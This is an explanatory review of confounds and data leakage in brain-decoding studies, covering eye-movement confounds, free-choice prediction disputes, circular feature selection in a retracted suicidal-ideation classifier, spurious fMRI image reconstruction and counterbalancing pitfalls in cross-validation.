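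Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes proposed estimating the prevalence of the effect instead, meaning the proportion of people in the population who have it. This would show how weak the result is in the example with four people. It would not help in the earlier example, where half the participants found rule A harder and half found rule B harder, because difficulty makes the rules decodable in every participant, so the prevalence is 100%.

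A test that keeps the direction of the effect would detect that case. For example, researchers can align participants' brain data, train a classifier on some participants, and test it on others. If the training group contains equal numbers of people who find A harder and people who find B harder, the classifier has no consistent difference to learn and will perform at chance. If it is trained only on people who find A harder and tested only on people who find B harder, it will mislabel most trials, with an accuracy of about 40%.

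But the same test would miss a real rule code whose layout differs from person to person. If the hyperacuity account of V1 were right, for example, a voxel could respond more strongly to vertical edges in one person and to horizontal edges in another. A test that required the same pattern across people would then miss the orientation code, even though every person had one.

A directional test is therefore fair for the claim that people share a common pattern for a rule. A null result is only weak evidence against the claim that each person's brain distinguishes the rules somehow. A positive result can't be explained by differences that cancel across people, but a difference they share could still produce it. If nearly everyone finds rule A harder, a classifier can learn the effect of difficulty from one group and apply it successfully to another.

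Woolgar and colleagues concluded that researchers should not return to a less sensitive method just because decoding brings extra complications. That is reasonable, but researchers then have to look for confounds in each participant as well as in the group. One option is to record which rule was slower for each person while allowing the brain patterns to differ between people. For each person, researchers can use trials of a single rule to estimate the pattern of activity on slow trials minus fast trials, then compare it with the pattern for rule A minus rule B. If reaction time explains the decoding, the two patterns should be similar in people who were slower under rule A and opposite in people who were slower under rule B. There is no reason to expect this reversal if the rule code is unrelated to reaction time.

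## Image properties, eye position and past choices as hidden differences

Conditions can also differ in unplanned ways other than difficulty. Pictures of faces and houses differ in their outlines and textures as well as in what they depict. People who are remembering different things may look in slightly different directions, and someone who has just pressed the left button is more likely to press the right one next. Each of these differences has made successful decoding harder to interpret.

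### Object categories

The ventral visual pathway runs from the back of the brain along the underside of the temporal lobe. Some of its regions respond more to faces than to other objects, while others respond more to places, body parts or written words. Patterns of activity across the pathway distinguish many more categories. Researchers often conclude from these patterns that category organizes the pathway, even though pictures from the same category also look alike. A region that responded only to certain edges at certain places in the image would also respond differently to faces and houses.

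In *Low-Level Image Properties of Visual Objects Predict Patterns of Neural Response*, Rice, Watson and colleagues (2014) tested this by showing 20 people pictures of bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes. They described each picture with 512 numbers, the strengths of eight orientations at four spatial frequencies in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. They then compared a table of similarities between the fMRI patterns with a table of similarities between the pictures. Each table had 15 entries, five comparing a category with itself and ten comparing different categories. The correlation between the tables was 0.79.

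A category code could produce much of that correlation, because two sets of faces belong to the same category and also look alike. Rice and colleagues therefore removed the five comparisons within a category, and the correlation was still 0.53. They reasoned that if the patterns reflected only category, visual similarity should not predict which categories had similar patterns. This reasoning assumes that every pair of categories is equally different in meaning. If categories with related meanings have similar patterns and also tend to look alike, a code for meaning could account for part of the 0.53.

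In a second experiment, 20 other people viewed six famous faces. The correlation was 0.44 with all comparisons but −0.03 without the comparisons of each face with itself. The image measure did not predict which faces had similar patterns across the pathway as a whole. A weak correlation of 0.24 remained in one part of the fusiform gyrus, a region associated with face processing.

A more direct test keeps some of the image properties but makes the object unrecognizable. Coggan, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Category-selective patterns of neural response in the ventral visual pathway*, did this by phase-scrambling, which keeps the strength of each grating in an image but shifts its stripes by a random amount. They scrambled images either globally, across the whole image, or locally, within each square of an 8 × 8 grid, which preserves the object's rough outline. The 22 participants saw the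 globally scrambled images first and the intact ones last, so that seeing the intact images could not help them recognize the scrambled ones.

| Images | Objects named correctly by a separate group | Correlation with the group's similarity table for intact images | Average correlation for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98.4% | – | 0.92 |
| Locally scrambled | 6.9% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Globally scrambled | 0.8% | 0.53 | 0.23 |

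The 0.92 is the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the data. When Coggan and colleagues excluded the early visual areas V1 to V4, the group correlations hardly changed (0.85 and 0.55).

These correlations include comparisons within a category, so they would be positive even if intact and scrambled shoes produced two unrelated but equally consistent patterns. Coggan and colleagues ruled this out by comparing the patterns for intact images with those for locally scrambled ones. The resulting table correlated at 0.93 with the table for intact images. Locally scrambled shoes therefore produce a pattern similar to the one for intact shoes, even though people can rarely recognize them as shoes.

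A classifier can use this information too. *Cortical and subcortical signatures of conscious object recognition* reports that the original category of phase-scrambled images could be decoded from early visual and ventral temporal cortex (p = 0.001 for both). The analysis included some scrambled images that participants said they recognized, so it is weaker evidence than Coggan's that decoding doesn't require recognition.

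Image properties do not explain everything, because both kinds of scrambled image fell significantly short of the noise ceiling. Coggan and colleagues accept that category could explain the rest, but so could features that scrambling destroys, such as continuous edges. *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties* reports that patterns for scrambled objects emerge much like those for intact objects but do not last as long.

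Researchers who defend a category code have tried to design picture sets that separate category from appearance. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* describes a set of 54 pictures that Bracci and Op de Beeck created in 2016. The set crosses six categories, including animals, tools and musical objects, with nine shapes, so an animal and a tool can share a shape, while two animals have different shapes. If a brain region follows shape, its patterns should be more similar for an animal and a similarly shaped tool than for two animals. If it follows category, the reverse should hold.

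*Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports how well shape and category each explained the fMRI patterns, using partial correlations to separate the two. From V1 to the front of the ventral temporal cortex, the score for shape fell from 18% to 10%, while the score for category rose from −6% to 40%. The low category score in V1 also matters, because V1 should have distinguished the categories if they had still differed in simple properties such as the position and orientation of edges.

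However, images matched for shape may still differ in texture. *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency* (He, Hung and Cheung, 2020) used round and elongated animals and tools with comparable gist statistics, the kind of image measure Rice and colleagues had used. A classical analysis still found robust category-selective responses.

The two sets of results are compatible. Image properties can produce much of the pattern that researchers find with ordinary pictures, so decoding faces and houses with such pictures is poor evidence for a category code. Matched pictures provide better evidence, but researchers can only match properties they have thought to measure. A critic can always propose a more complex visual feature that animals share and tools lack. At some point, though, a feature that picks out all animals and nothing else becomes hard to distinguish from a representation of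 the category.

### Eye position

V1 maps the retina, not the screen. If a person's gaze moves by half a degree, the image of the screen shifts by the same amount on the retina. Voxels' receptive fields along one edge of a stimulus may then cover less of it, while those along the opposite edge cover more. The average response may stay the same, but the pattern changes. If people look in slightly different directions in two conditions, a classifier can therefore distinguish the conditions from V1 activity, even if V1 contains no other information about them.

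Shifts in eye position can matter even when the screen is almost blank, as it is while people hold something in memory, because the fixation point and the edges of the screen move across the retina. Eye position also affects how strongly early visual cortex responds, even when the stimulus stays at the same place on the retina.

Mostert, Albers and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations*, found this confound in their own data. Their experiment used magnetoencephalography (MEG) rather than fMRI. MEG measures the magnetic fields of brain activity with sensors around the head. Twenty-four people saw a grating in one of three orientations for about a fifth of a second, then had to keep it in mind for eight seconds, in some trials while rotating it mentally. The researchers originally aimed to track the remembered orientation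 through the delay by decoding it from the MEG signals.

To check for eye movements, Mostert and colleagues gave the same kind of classifier only the horizontal and vertical position of the gaze, and it could still identify the remembered grating. They had already tried to remove eye-movement signals from the MEG data, but their results suggested that some remained. The paper also presents the analysis as it would have looked without eye tracking, and those results could easily have been mistaken for a discovery about memory.

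The researchers trained the classifier on separate blocks in which people watched gratings while looking for a flicker in the fixation point. This task drew attention away from the gratings and encouraged steady gaze. A classifier trained on these blocks learns how the brain responds to a visible orientation, but it cannot learn that people look in a certain direction when they remember a certain grating. Those eye movements therefore should not help it when it is tested on the memory task. The drawback is that the classifier will miss a memory whose pattern differs from that of a visible grating.

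MEG sensors can pick up magnetic fields from the eyes, so we can't infer the size of the problem in fMRI from its size in MEG. Eye position can still affect decoding through the retinotopic map in both. The confound is also unlikely to affect all fMRI decoding equally. *No evidence for confounding orientation-dependent fixational eye movements under baseline conditions* repeated one of the original orientation experiments with an eye tracker instead of a scanner, and found no evidence that eye movements revealed the orientation when people viewed gratings passively. That agrees with Kamitani and Tong's finding that each hemisphere predicted the grating on the opposite side far better than the one on its own side. But a later study, *Evidence for confounding eye movements under attempted fixation*, found that eye movements became systematic when the task required active viewing, even though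 participants were trying to keep their eyes still. Memory tasks are therefore more exposed to the confound than passive viewing.

Eye movements could also produce a false difference between groups of people. *Linking Cognitive Integrity to Working Memory Dynamics in the Aging Human Brain*, another MEG study, decoded a remembered location from gaze direction in every group it tested, but the precision of this decoding differed significantly between people with mild cognitive impairment and healthy people. If brain decoding also differed between the groups, part of that difference could reflect how their eyes moved.

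Gaze can explain a decoding result only if it both varies with the condition and affects the brain data that the classifier uses. *A direct neural signature of serial dependence in working memory* checked both, and found that gaze was systematically related to the direction of motion that people saw and remembered, but not to the MEG data. Gaze also varied considerably between people, so a check on the group's average gaze could have missed its relationship with motion direction.

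### Predicting a free choice

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) asked people to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A letter on the screen changed every half second, and people reported which letter was showing when they made up their minds. A classifier could predict the choice with about 60% accuracy from activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, seven seconds before the reported decision. Because the blood response lags behind neural activity, Soon and colleagues estimated that the neural activity occurred up to ten seconds before the decision. They concluded that the brain begins to prepare a choice long before the person is aware of it. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment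 with a stronger scanner and got 57% accuracy.

Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, repeated the task without a scanner and trained a classifier to predict each choice from the previous choice alone. Its accuracy was 61.6% among the 12 people whose choices were balanced enough to meet Soon's criterion for taking part. Among all 19 people with usable data, it was 55.4%, which was not significantly above chance. In a second task, people chose between adding and subtracting two numbers, and the previous choice predicted the next with 64.1% accuracy. An earlier fMRI study of that task had reported accuracies of 71% in one frontal region and 61% in another.

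The original group then found the same dependence in its own participants. In *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013) predicted each choice from previous ones with 64% accuracy in the 2008 experiment and 62% in a later one on addition and subtraction. People switched more often than chance, and 65% of choices in the 2008 data differed from the one before.

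Soon and colleagues checked in 2008 whether successive choices depended on each other by counting runs of identical choices. Random choices produce runs of one, two and three with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, an exponential decline, and the data looked similar. But someone who switches 65% of the time produces these runs with probabilities of 65%, 23% and 8%, which is a steeper exponential decline. An exponential shape therefore cannot rule out dependence between choices.

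Allefeld and colleagues used a better measure, the entropy rate, which is 1 bit per choice for perfectly random behaviour. They obtained about 0.95 bits and described the choices as close to random. But entropy changes little when the probability of switching is near 50%. A constant 65% tendency to switch still gives 0.93 bits, so one could guess nearly two out of three choices correctly in a sequence that is close to random by this measure.

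### Could the classifier have read the previous choice?

Suppose that a brain region retains a trace of the last choice and contains nothing about the next one. If a classifier can read the last choice with accuracy *a*, and the person switches with probability *s*, the classifier can predict the next choice with accuracy

*as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*).

The first term covers trials where the classifier reads the trace correctly and the person switches. The second covers trials where it misreads the trace but the person repeats the choice, so the two errors cancel. With *s* = 0.65, a perfect trace gives 65% accuracy. To reach 60%, the classifier must read the previous choice correctly about 83% of the time. In Soon's data, decoding from the motor cortex reached at most about 75% accuracy shortly after the button press.

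So the similarity between the 60% from brain activity and the 61.6% from behaviour is weaker evidence for a confound than it appears. The behavioural classifier is given the previous choice, while the brain classifier would have to recover it from a noisy signal many seconds later. Allefeld and colleagues add that the two accuracies are not directly comparable, because the brain classifier used patterns estimated from whole runs instead of single trials. Averaging over a run reduces noise, so the 83% is only a rough guide. Lages and Jaworska themselves wrote that their results were not sufficient to dismiss the fMRI findings.

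The timing of the signal had seemed to rule out a trace of the previous choice, because button presses came an average of 21.6 seconds into a trial and decoding improved with time since the previous trial. Lages and Jaworska replied that people in their replication often waited only a short time between choices. When researchers align the data to the next decision, activity left over from the previous choice in these short intervals can concentrate in a particular window before that decision instead of fading steadily.

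The original group responded with a more direct test, repeating the decoding with each trial labeled by the previous choice (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014, *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*). If the classifier had relied on a trace of the previous choice, accuracy should have risen. With a 65% switching rate, the trace would differ between the average left and right trials by only 30% of its full size under the original labels, but by its full size under the new ones. None of the regions contained significant information about the previous choice, and when the researchers combined the regions, accuracy was significantly lower than with the original labels.

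The comparison between the two sets of labels somewhat favours the original labels, because the researchers had selected these regions for their success in predicting the next choice. But that selection cannot easily explain why the classifier would fail to detect a trace more than three times as strong. The reanalysis is good evidence that the classifier was not simply decoding the previous choice.

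Lages and Jaworska had also proposed that the region might signal whether the person is about to switch buttons or repeat the last press, regardless of which button that involves. In their example, someone presses left 12 times and right 20 times. If the choices are independent, about 62.5% of left presses follow a right press, so they are switches, but only 37.5% of right presses are switches. A classifier that could detect an upcoming switch would predict the button with 62.5% accuracy. Selecting equal numbers of left and right trials, as Soon and colleagues did, would not prevent this, because the left trials would still contain more switches.

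The relabelling test also bears on this possibility, though the 2014 reply does not make this argument. With only two buttons, switches from left to right alternate with switches from right to left, so the two kinds are equally common. A switching signal therefore reveals the previous and next choices equally well, and if it explained the decoding, accuracy should have stayed the same after relabelling. The participants' choices were also too balanced for this explanation. They chose their preferred button about 54% of the time on average, according to figures from Allefeld and colleagues, so even a perfect switching signal would predict the button with only about 55% accuracy.

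Ruling out these two explanations does not show that the frontopolar cortex had begun to make the decision. According to Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, the next choice must develop in some way from the brain's state after the last one, and the signal could be an early bias that the person often overrides. An accuracy of 60% is at least as consistent with a weak influence as with a decision already made.

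A new experiment could avoid much of the dispute by selecting equal numbers of all four pairs of successive choices, as Lages and Jaworska recommend, so that the previous choice would not predict the next one. If people switched 65% of the time, this would keep about 70% of the trials. Balancing pairs might still not be enough, because Allefeld and colleagues found that most people's choices depended on the previous two. Removing that dependence would require equal numbers of all eight sequences of three choices, but each of Soon's runs contained only about ten choices.

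## Overlap between training and test data

Differences in image properties, gaze or past choices can mislead researchers even when they test a classifier on completely separate data. Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the classifier during training. A classifier that relies on a confound will keep working on new data as long as the confound is present, but one that relies on leakage will fail, because its accuracy came from how the researchers divided or prepared the original data.

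### Images from the same block

Many fMRI experiments present one condition for a block of about 30 seconds while the scanner records an image every two or three seconds. Because the blood response is slow, neighbouring images are alike. If researchers split the images at random into training and test sets, a classifier can match a test image to training images from the same block instead of recognizing the condition.

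Suppose a voxel does not respond to the task, but its signal drifts. In four successive blocks it averages 1, 4, 9 and 6, and the images within a block differ from that average by at most 0.2. The classifier gives each test image the label of the training image with the closest value. With a random split of the images, the closest training image comes from the same block, so the classifier is always right. To hold out whole blocks, we set aside one block of each condition, train on the other two, and repeat this for all four combinations.

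| Order of conditions | Accuracy with images split at random | Accuracy with whole blocks held out |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 100% | 50% |
| A, A, B, B | 100% | 75% |
| A, B, B, A | 100% | 25% |
| Average | 100% | 50% |

The three orders cover every way of dividing four blocks into two pairs. Holding out whole blocks gives the correct average, but the result of a single experiment can still be far from it.

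Schreiber and Krekelberg simulated random activity and found that randomly splitting images into training and test sets inflated accuracy most when there were many voxels and few images. They had discarded the first 16 seconds of each 32-second block to let the response to the previous block fade, but this could not prevent the inflation, which came from the resemblance between images within the same block.

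Holding out blocks works if the time between training and test blocks is longer than the blood response lasts. But breathing, head motion and scanner drift can make images resemble each other over longer periods, as Schreiber and Krekelberg note, so holding out a whole run is safer. Averaging each block into a single pattern, as in *Knowing with Which Eye We See*, also keeps a block from being split between training and test data.

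### Why standard significance tests fail

Standard significance tests are unreliable even when the data are split correctly, because the folds share most of their training data. Schreiber and Krekelberg ran a t-test across folds on pure noise and got too many false positives, even when they tested each block only once.

A binomial test can produce too many or too few false positives. It produced too many when each block was tested ten times. When 15 folds were treated as 15 coin flips, it produced none in 1,000 noise data sets, although a correct test would have produced about 50.

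Shuffling the labels of individual images also fails. Images in the same block tend to be right or wrong together, so real accuracies vary widely between experiments, as the 25%, 50% and 75% in the table do. Shuffling individual labels breaks up the blocks, so the shuffled accuracies are too close to 50% and an ordinary result from noise looks exceptional.

If researchers shuffle the labels of entire blocks, the shuffled data keep the same structure as the real data. This can expose a bad split. In the drifting voxel example, a random split gives 100% accuracy for every order of the labels, so accuracy would be no higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones.

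Schreiber and Krekelberg accept an ordinary t-test on participants' accuracies, provided that each person's accuracy is unbiased. If the same leak raises everyone's accuracy, adding participants only makes the false result more significant.

### Estimates for neighbouring trials

When trials follow each other quickly, the blood responses to them overlap. In 2014, Mumford, Davis and Poldrack examined how the estimated response heights of neighbouring trials can depend on each other.

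Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the time courses that two neighbouring trials should produce, each scaled to length 1. Their overlap is ρ = *x*₁·*x*₂, which is 0 if the responses do not overlap and 1 if they coincide. Suppose that the recorded signal is

*y* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *e*,

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the true heights and *e* is noise that is independent from image to image.

If the researcher fits both trials in the same regression, the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −ρ. The regression has to divide the signal from the shared period between the trials, so giving too much to one means giving too little to the other. If the researcher fits each trial alone, the estimate for the first is

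*x*₁·*y* = *b*₁ + ρ*b*₂ + *x*₁·*e*.

The errors now correlate at +ρ because the same noise enters both estimates. Each estimate also contains part of the other trial's real response. With an overlap of 0.5, the errors correlate at −0.5 or +0.5, depending on the method.

Correlation between neighbouring trials matters when one is in the training data and the other is in the test data. If the correlation is positive, the test trial resembles its neighbour, which makes the classifier more accurate when the two trials have the same label and less accurate when they don't. A negative correlation has the opposite effect.

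| How the researcher fits the trials | Neighbours usually share a condition | Neighbours usually differ in condition |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Accuracy too low | Accuracy too high |
| One at a time | Accuracy too high | Accuracy too low |

Noise in real fMRI data isn't independent from image to image, so these directions are only a guide. Schreiber and Krekelberg saw no reason why regression estimates would be free of the problems they had found in raw images, but thought establishing the size of the effect would take careful simulations. They also recommended balancing the order of trials in fast designs.

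Putting whole runs into either the training or the test data prevents this kind of leakage, because trials from different runs share no images. It does not help if the order of conditions is a confound. If condition B always follows condition A, and A always follows a pause, the B trials in every run may contain some of the response to A.

### Selecting features with the test data

An fMRI scan covers the brain with around 500,000 voxels, so researchers usually select the most useful ones before training a classifier. If they select voxels using the whole data set, the test data influence the classifier before cross-validation begins. Kriegeskorte and colleagues called this double dipping, or circular analysis, in 2009.

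Suppose a study compares 17 patients with 17 healthy people using 750 measurements per person, all of them pure noise. For each measurement, a rule labels everyone with a value above zero as a patient. The rule should be right for about 17 of the 34 people. But with the best of the 750 measurements, it will typically be right for about 26 people, or 76%, by chance.

Leaving people out one at a time after this selection will not reveal the problem, because the researchers have already used everyone's data to choose the measurement. They have to repeat the selection in each fold without the test person's data, which brings the expected accuracy back to 50%. A permutation test likewise has to shuffle the labels before the selection and repeat the selection for every shuffle.

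Choosing participants can have the same effect. If researchers drop the participants whom a classifier gets wrong, its measured accuracy will rise even if the data are noise.

### The retracted study of suicidal thinking

In 2017, a group led by Marcel Just of Carnegie Mellon University reported that a classifier could identify young adults with suicidal thoughts from fMRI. The study compared 17 people who had such thoughts with 17 who did not. In the scanner, participants thought about 30 words, including "death", "cruelty" and "praise". The classifier trained on 33 participants at a time and predicted the group of the remaining one with 91% accuracy.

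Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to ‘predict’ suicidal ideation*, traced the problem to the selection of words and brain regions. The classifier used only six of the 30 words and five of about 25 regions. Just's group had chosen them with a forward stepwise search, which repeatedly adds the item that most improves classification. There are 593,775 ways to choose six words from 30, so a search has many chances to find a set that happens to fit these 34 people. With 30 words and 25 regions, each person has 750 measurements, as in the noise example.

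The group excluded the test person when it identified voxels with stable responses, so that step was sound. But Verstynen and Kording could see no way to choose a single set of words and regions for everyone without using data from all participants, including each test person.

They reran the classifier with the group's code and data.

| Words and regions given to the classifier | Accuracy (chance 50%) |
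|---|---|
| The published words and regions | 91% |
| All words, published regions | 59% |
| Published words, all stable regions | 65% |
| All words and all stable regions | 41% |
| Words and regions from Verstynen and Kording's own stepwise search | 32% |

The 41% is the only figure in the table without circular selection. It means that 14 of 34 people were classified correctly, which is consistent with guessing. However, a classifier with hundreds of measurements and only 33 people to learn from could easily miss a real difference confined to a few words. The reanalysis therefore removes the evidence for a difference between the groups but does not rule one out.

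The 32% is not an unbiased estimate of accuracy, because Verstynen and Kording's own search also used every participant's data. The search selected only one word, "vitality", and two regions, one of which was among the original five. This shows how unstable the selection was. Just's group had not shared its exact selection code, so Verstynen and Kording concluded only that the published accuracy was probably inflated.

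Dukart et al. (2021) had already criticized the choice of participants. The group had enrolled 79 people but left more than half out of the main analysis because their brain activity did not distinguish the 30 words well enough. It later applied the classifier to the 21 excluded people with suicidal thoughts and reported 87% accuracy, which also counted the original 17 controls. It did not test the 24 excluded controls. If noisy data made the classifier more likely to label someone suicidal, it would have done well on the 21 people because their data were noisy, and only testing the excluded controls could have revealed this.

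Dukart et al. also varied six settings of the analysis, such as the minimum size of a voxel cluster. For all six, the value the group had used gave the highest accuracy, although the group had not described searching for the best values. The group may have done a search without reporting it. Or it may have fixed the settings first and then chosen words and regions that worked well with them, so any later change would make the classifier less accurate.

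Just's group defended the study against earlier criticism and said that a larger one was under way, according to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023). The group confirmed the flaw while revising its reply to Verstynen and Kording, and retracted the paper in April 2023. The retraction notice stated that the features "were tuned to that particular dataset" and that the accuracy was therefore an overestimate. Simon Eickhoff, a co-author of the 2021 criticism, told Retraction Watch that he would have preferred to keep the article online with the critiques.

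The group's larger study, *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026), included 89 people with suicidal thoughts and 65 without. Dolan (2026) reports an accuracy of about 57 to 61% in *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts*. Always answering "suicidal thoughts" would be right for 58% of these people, so how to interpret this accuracy depends on whether the researchers corrected for the unequal groups. They also excluded 77 other people whose attention had wandered.

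In the new study, words related to suicide distinguished the groups, but positive and negative words did not. Yet five of the six words selected in 2017 were positive or negative, such as "carefree" and "trouble". We would expect this if the original search had mostly found noise.

### Test pictures that resemble the training pictures

Overlap can inflate results even when the training and test data come from separate scans of different pictures. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined methods that use fMRI to reconstruct what a person is looking at, including one by Takagi and Nishimoto and another by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both of these methods had produced realistic versions of photographs that were not in the training data, which suggested that they could reconstruct pictures of any kind.

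The methods first use a regression to translate brain activity into features, which are lists of numbers that describe a picture. Some features capture layout, while others capture meaning and come from CLIP, a neural network trained to match pictures with captions. A diffusion model, the kind of program that generates pictures from text, then turns the features into an image. It makes realistic pictures from almost any features, so realism is not evidence that the reconstruction is accurate.

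Both methods used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains about 30,000 brain responses per person. Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP features of its photographs and found only about 40 clusters, each of which they could describe in a word such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test photographs shared these clusters, and many test photographs closely matched training photographs even in layout. A method that identified only the cluster could therefore produce a convincing image of a giraffe without any information specific to the photograph.

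Shirakawa and colleagues then tried the methods on Deeprecon, a data set whose test pictures belong to different categories from its training pictures, and got much worse results. When people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods still generated realistic images that had little to do with the shapes. An older method, which uses features from the intermediate layers of an object-recognition network, reconstructed pictures faithfully from both data sets.

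This comparison has two weaknesses. The older method and Deeprecon both come from the laboratory of Yukiyasu Kamitani, the senior author of the critique. Deeprecon has only about 8,000 brain responses per person, so the newer methods may have performed worse because they had too little data.

A second test avoids both problems because it stays within the Natural Scenes Dataset. Shirakawa and colleagues removed an entire cluster, such as skiing, from the training data and tested the regression on pictures from that cluster. For comparison, they trained it on the same number of pictures without removing any cluster. With the cluster missing, the accuracy of identifying it from the predicted features was often 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 clusters.

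The mathematics of linear regression explains why. The predicted features for a new brain response are

ŷ = *m*₁*y*₁ + *m*₂*y*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*y*ₙ,

where *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the features of the *n* training pictures and the weights *m* depend on the brain activity. The regression can only mix features from the training pictures. If those pictures show nothing but giraffes and tennis matches, a person looking at a ski slope will usually produce a mixture of giraffe and tennis features. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse.

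In the simulations, increasing the number of clusters solved the problem even with the same amount of training data, while adding data did not if the number of clusters stayed small. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. Reconstructing new kinds of picture is therefore possible in principle if the training pictures are varied enough.

A popular way of scoring reconstructions hides the problem. In pairwise identification, a prediction counts as correct if it resembles the true picture more than it resembles another test picture. Suppose that the test pictures fall equally into *k* categories, and that a method always gets the category right but cannot tell pictures within a category apart. Its expected score is

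(1/*k*) × 50% + (1 − 1/*k*) × 100%.

The score is 75% with two categories and 98.75% with 40, even though the method has no information about a picture beyond its category.

Takagi and Nishimoto had also generated five images for each test picture and presented the one that matched it best. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure after shuffling each voxel's responses across the test pictures, which removed any relationship between the brain data and the pictures. They still obtained plausible reconstructions, but they showed examples instead of a success rate, so it is unclear how often this happens. Ozcelik and VanRullen had not selected their images this way.

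The shared clusters count as leakage only because the methods seemed to reconstruct the particular picture that someone was seeing. To show that fMRI can distinguish giraffes from tennis matches, researchers need to test on new pictures of giraffes and tennis matches, but the categories can be the same as in training. Shirakawa and colleagues accept that the generated images can usefully illustrate the category that someone is seeing. In that case, the methods decode the category from brain activity but don't reconstruct the picture itself.

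Test pictures can also overlap with the training data of the neural networks used in the analysis. The photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset come from a public collection, so CLIP or the image generator may have been trained on them. Shirakawa and colleagues recommend testing with pictures that are not on the internet.

### Which leaks matter most

*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to measure how several kinds of leakage affect prediction. The researchers predicted age, attention problems and scores on a reasoning test from functional connectivity, the correlations between activity in different brain regions. With 268 regions, each person has 35,778 connections, and the model used the 5% most closely related to the outcome. The table gives the correlation between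 predicted and actual values in one data set of about 400 to 600 young people, and how much each leak changed it.

| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation without leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Change from selecting connections with the test data included | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Change from duplicating 20% of participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Change from splitting families between training and test data | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

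Leaky feature selection made a model that could not predict attention problems at all appear useful. It barely changed the prediction of age, probably because age affects connectivity so strongly that the model would have detected those effects anyway. Leakage is therefore most dangerous when the real effect is weak or absent, which is also when an apparent success is most surprising and attracts the most attention.

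Including the test data when correcting for differences between scanning sites changed the correlations by no more than 0.01, and including it when regressing out other variables lowered them. Splitting families between the training and test data had little effect, partly because most participants had no relatives in the data set. In a sample of only twins, splitting families raised the correlations by 0.02 to 0.04.

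Both harmful leaks gave the model information about the test participants' outcomes. Leaky selection favours connections that match those outcomes, and a duplicated participant puts the correct answer in the training data. Correcting for scanning site doesn't use anyone's outcome, which may be why it did so little harm. But it could do much more harm if, for example, all patients had been scanned at one site and all healthy people at another.

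Leaky selection did the least harm in the largest data set, which had almost 8,000 participants. With so many people, the same connections stand out whichever fold the researchers leave out. The effects of leakage were also less predictable in small samples. In random subsamples of 100 people from that data set, splitting families across folds changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400 people, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. It shrank to −0.02 to +0.04 when Rosenblatt and colleagues took the median over ten random divisions into folds, so much of the spread came from the divisions rather than the families.

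A leak can also change which connections a model relies on while leaving its accuracy almost the same. Splitting families between training and test data barely affected prediction, but the model's weights correlated at 0.79 to 0.94 with those from the correct analysis. With leaky selection, the correlations were only 0.39 to 0.72. Researchers who interpret the weights could therefore draw different conclusions about the brain from two models that predict about equally well.

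Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a review that identified leakage in 329 papers across 17 scientific fields. Another review found that ten of 57 studies making predictions from brain images may have leaked information by reducing the number of variables across the whole data set before splitting it. Many methods of reducing variables ignore the outcome, so these studies may have inflated their results less than leaky selection would have. Rosenblatt and colleagues did not measure this leak, and determining its effect on any of the ten studies would require repeating the analysis with the reduction inside each fold.

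## Removing a confound and testing whether it matters

Holding out whole runs prevents most leakage, but a confound present in every run will still help the classifier. Researchers can balance the confound across conditions, subtract its effect from the data, or test the classifier on data where the confound is absent. Balancing and subtraction are much older than decoding, and both can go wrong when combined with cross-validation.

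### Balancing the order of conditions

Counterbalancing means pairing each condition equally often with every level of a possible confound. If the brain responds differently on the first and second trials of a run, for instance, condition A should come first in half of the runs and condition B in the other half.

*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which this fails completely. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of A and one of B. A brain region's signal is 10 on the first trial of each run and 20 on the second, regardless of which is A and which is B.

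| Run | Order | Signal for A | Signal for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | A, B | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | B, A | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | B, A | 20 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference. Suppose we hold out run 1 and train a classifier on the other three. In the training data, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns that a high signal means A. But in run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both trials wrong. The same happens when we hold out any other run, because two of the three remaining runs always have the opposite order. Accuracy is therefore 0% rather than the 50% expected by chance.

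The design is balanced across all four runs but not across any three of them. In real experiments the bias is usually less extreme, but Görgen and colleagues warn that it can hide a real effect or make accuracy significantly lower than chance. Adding participants or runs does not easily fix the bias, though many more trials per run would help. Other cross-validated measures have the same problem. For example, a cross-validated distance between two patterns will be negative.

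One possible solution is to choose the order of each run at random. Of the 16 possible sequences of four runs, six contain two runs of each order and give 0% accuracy. Another eight contain three runs of one order and give 75%, and the remaining two have the same order throughout and give 100%. Accuracy averages 50% across the 16 sequences, but no single experiment produces 50%.

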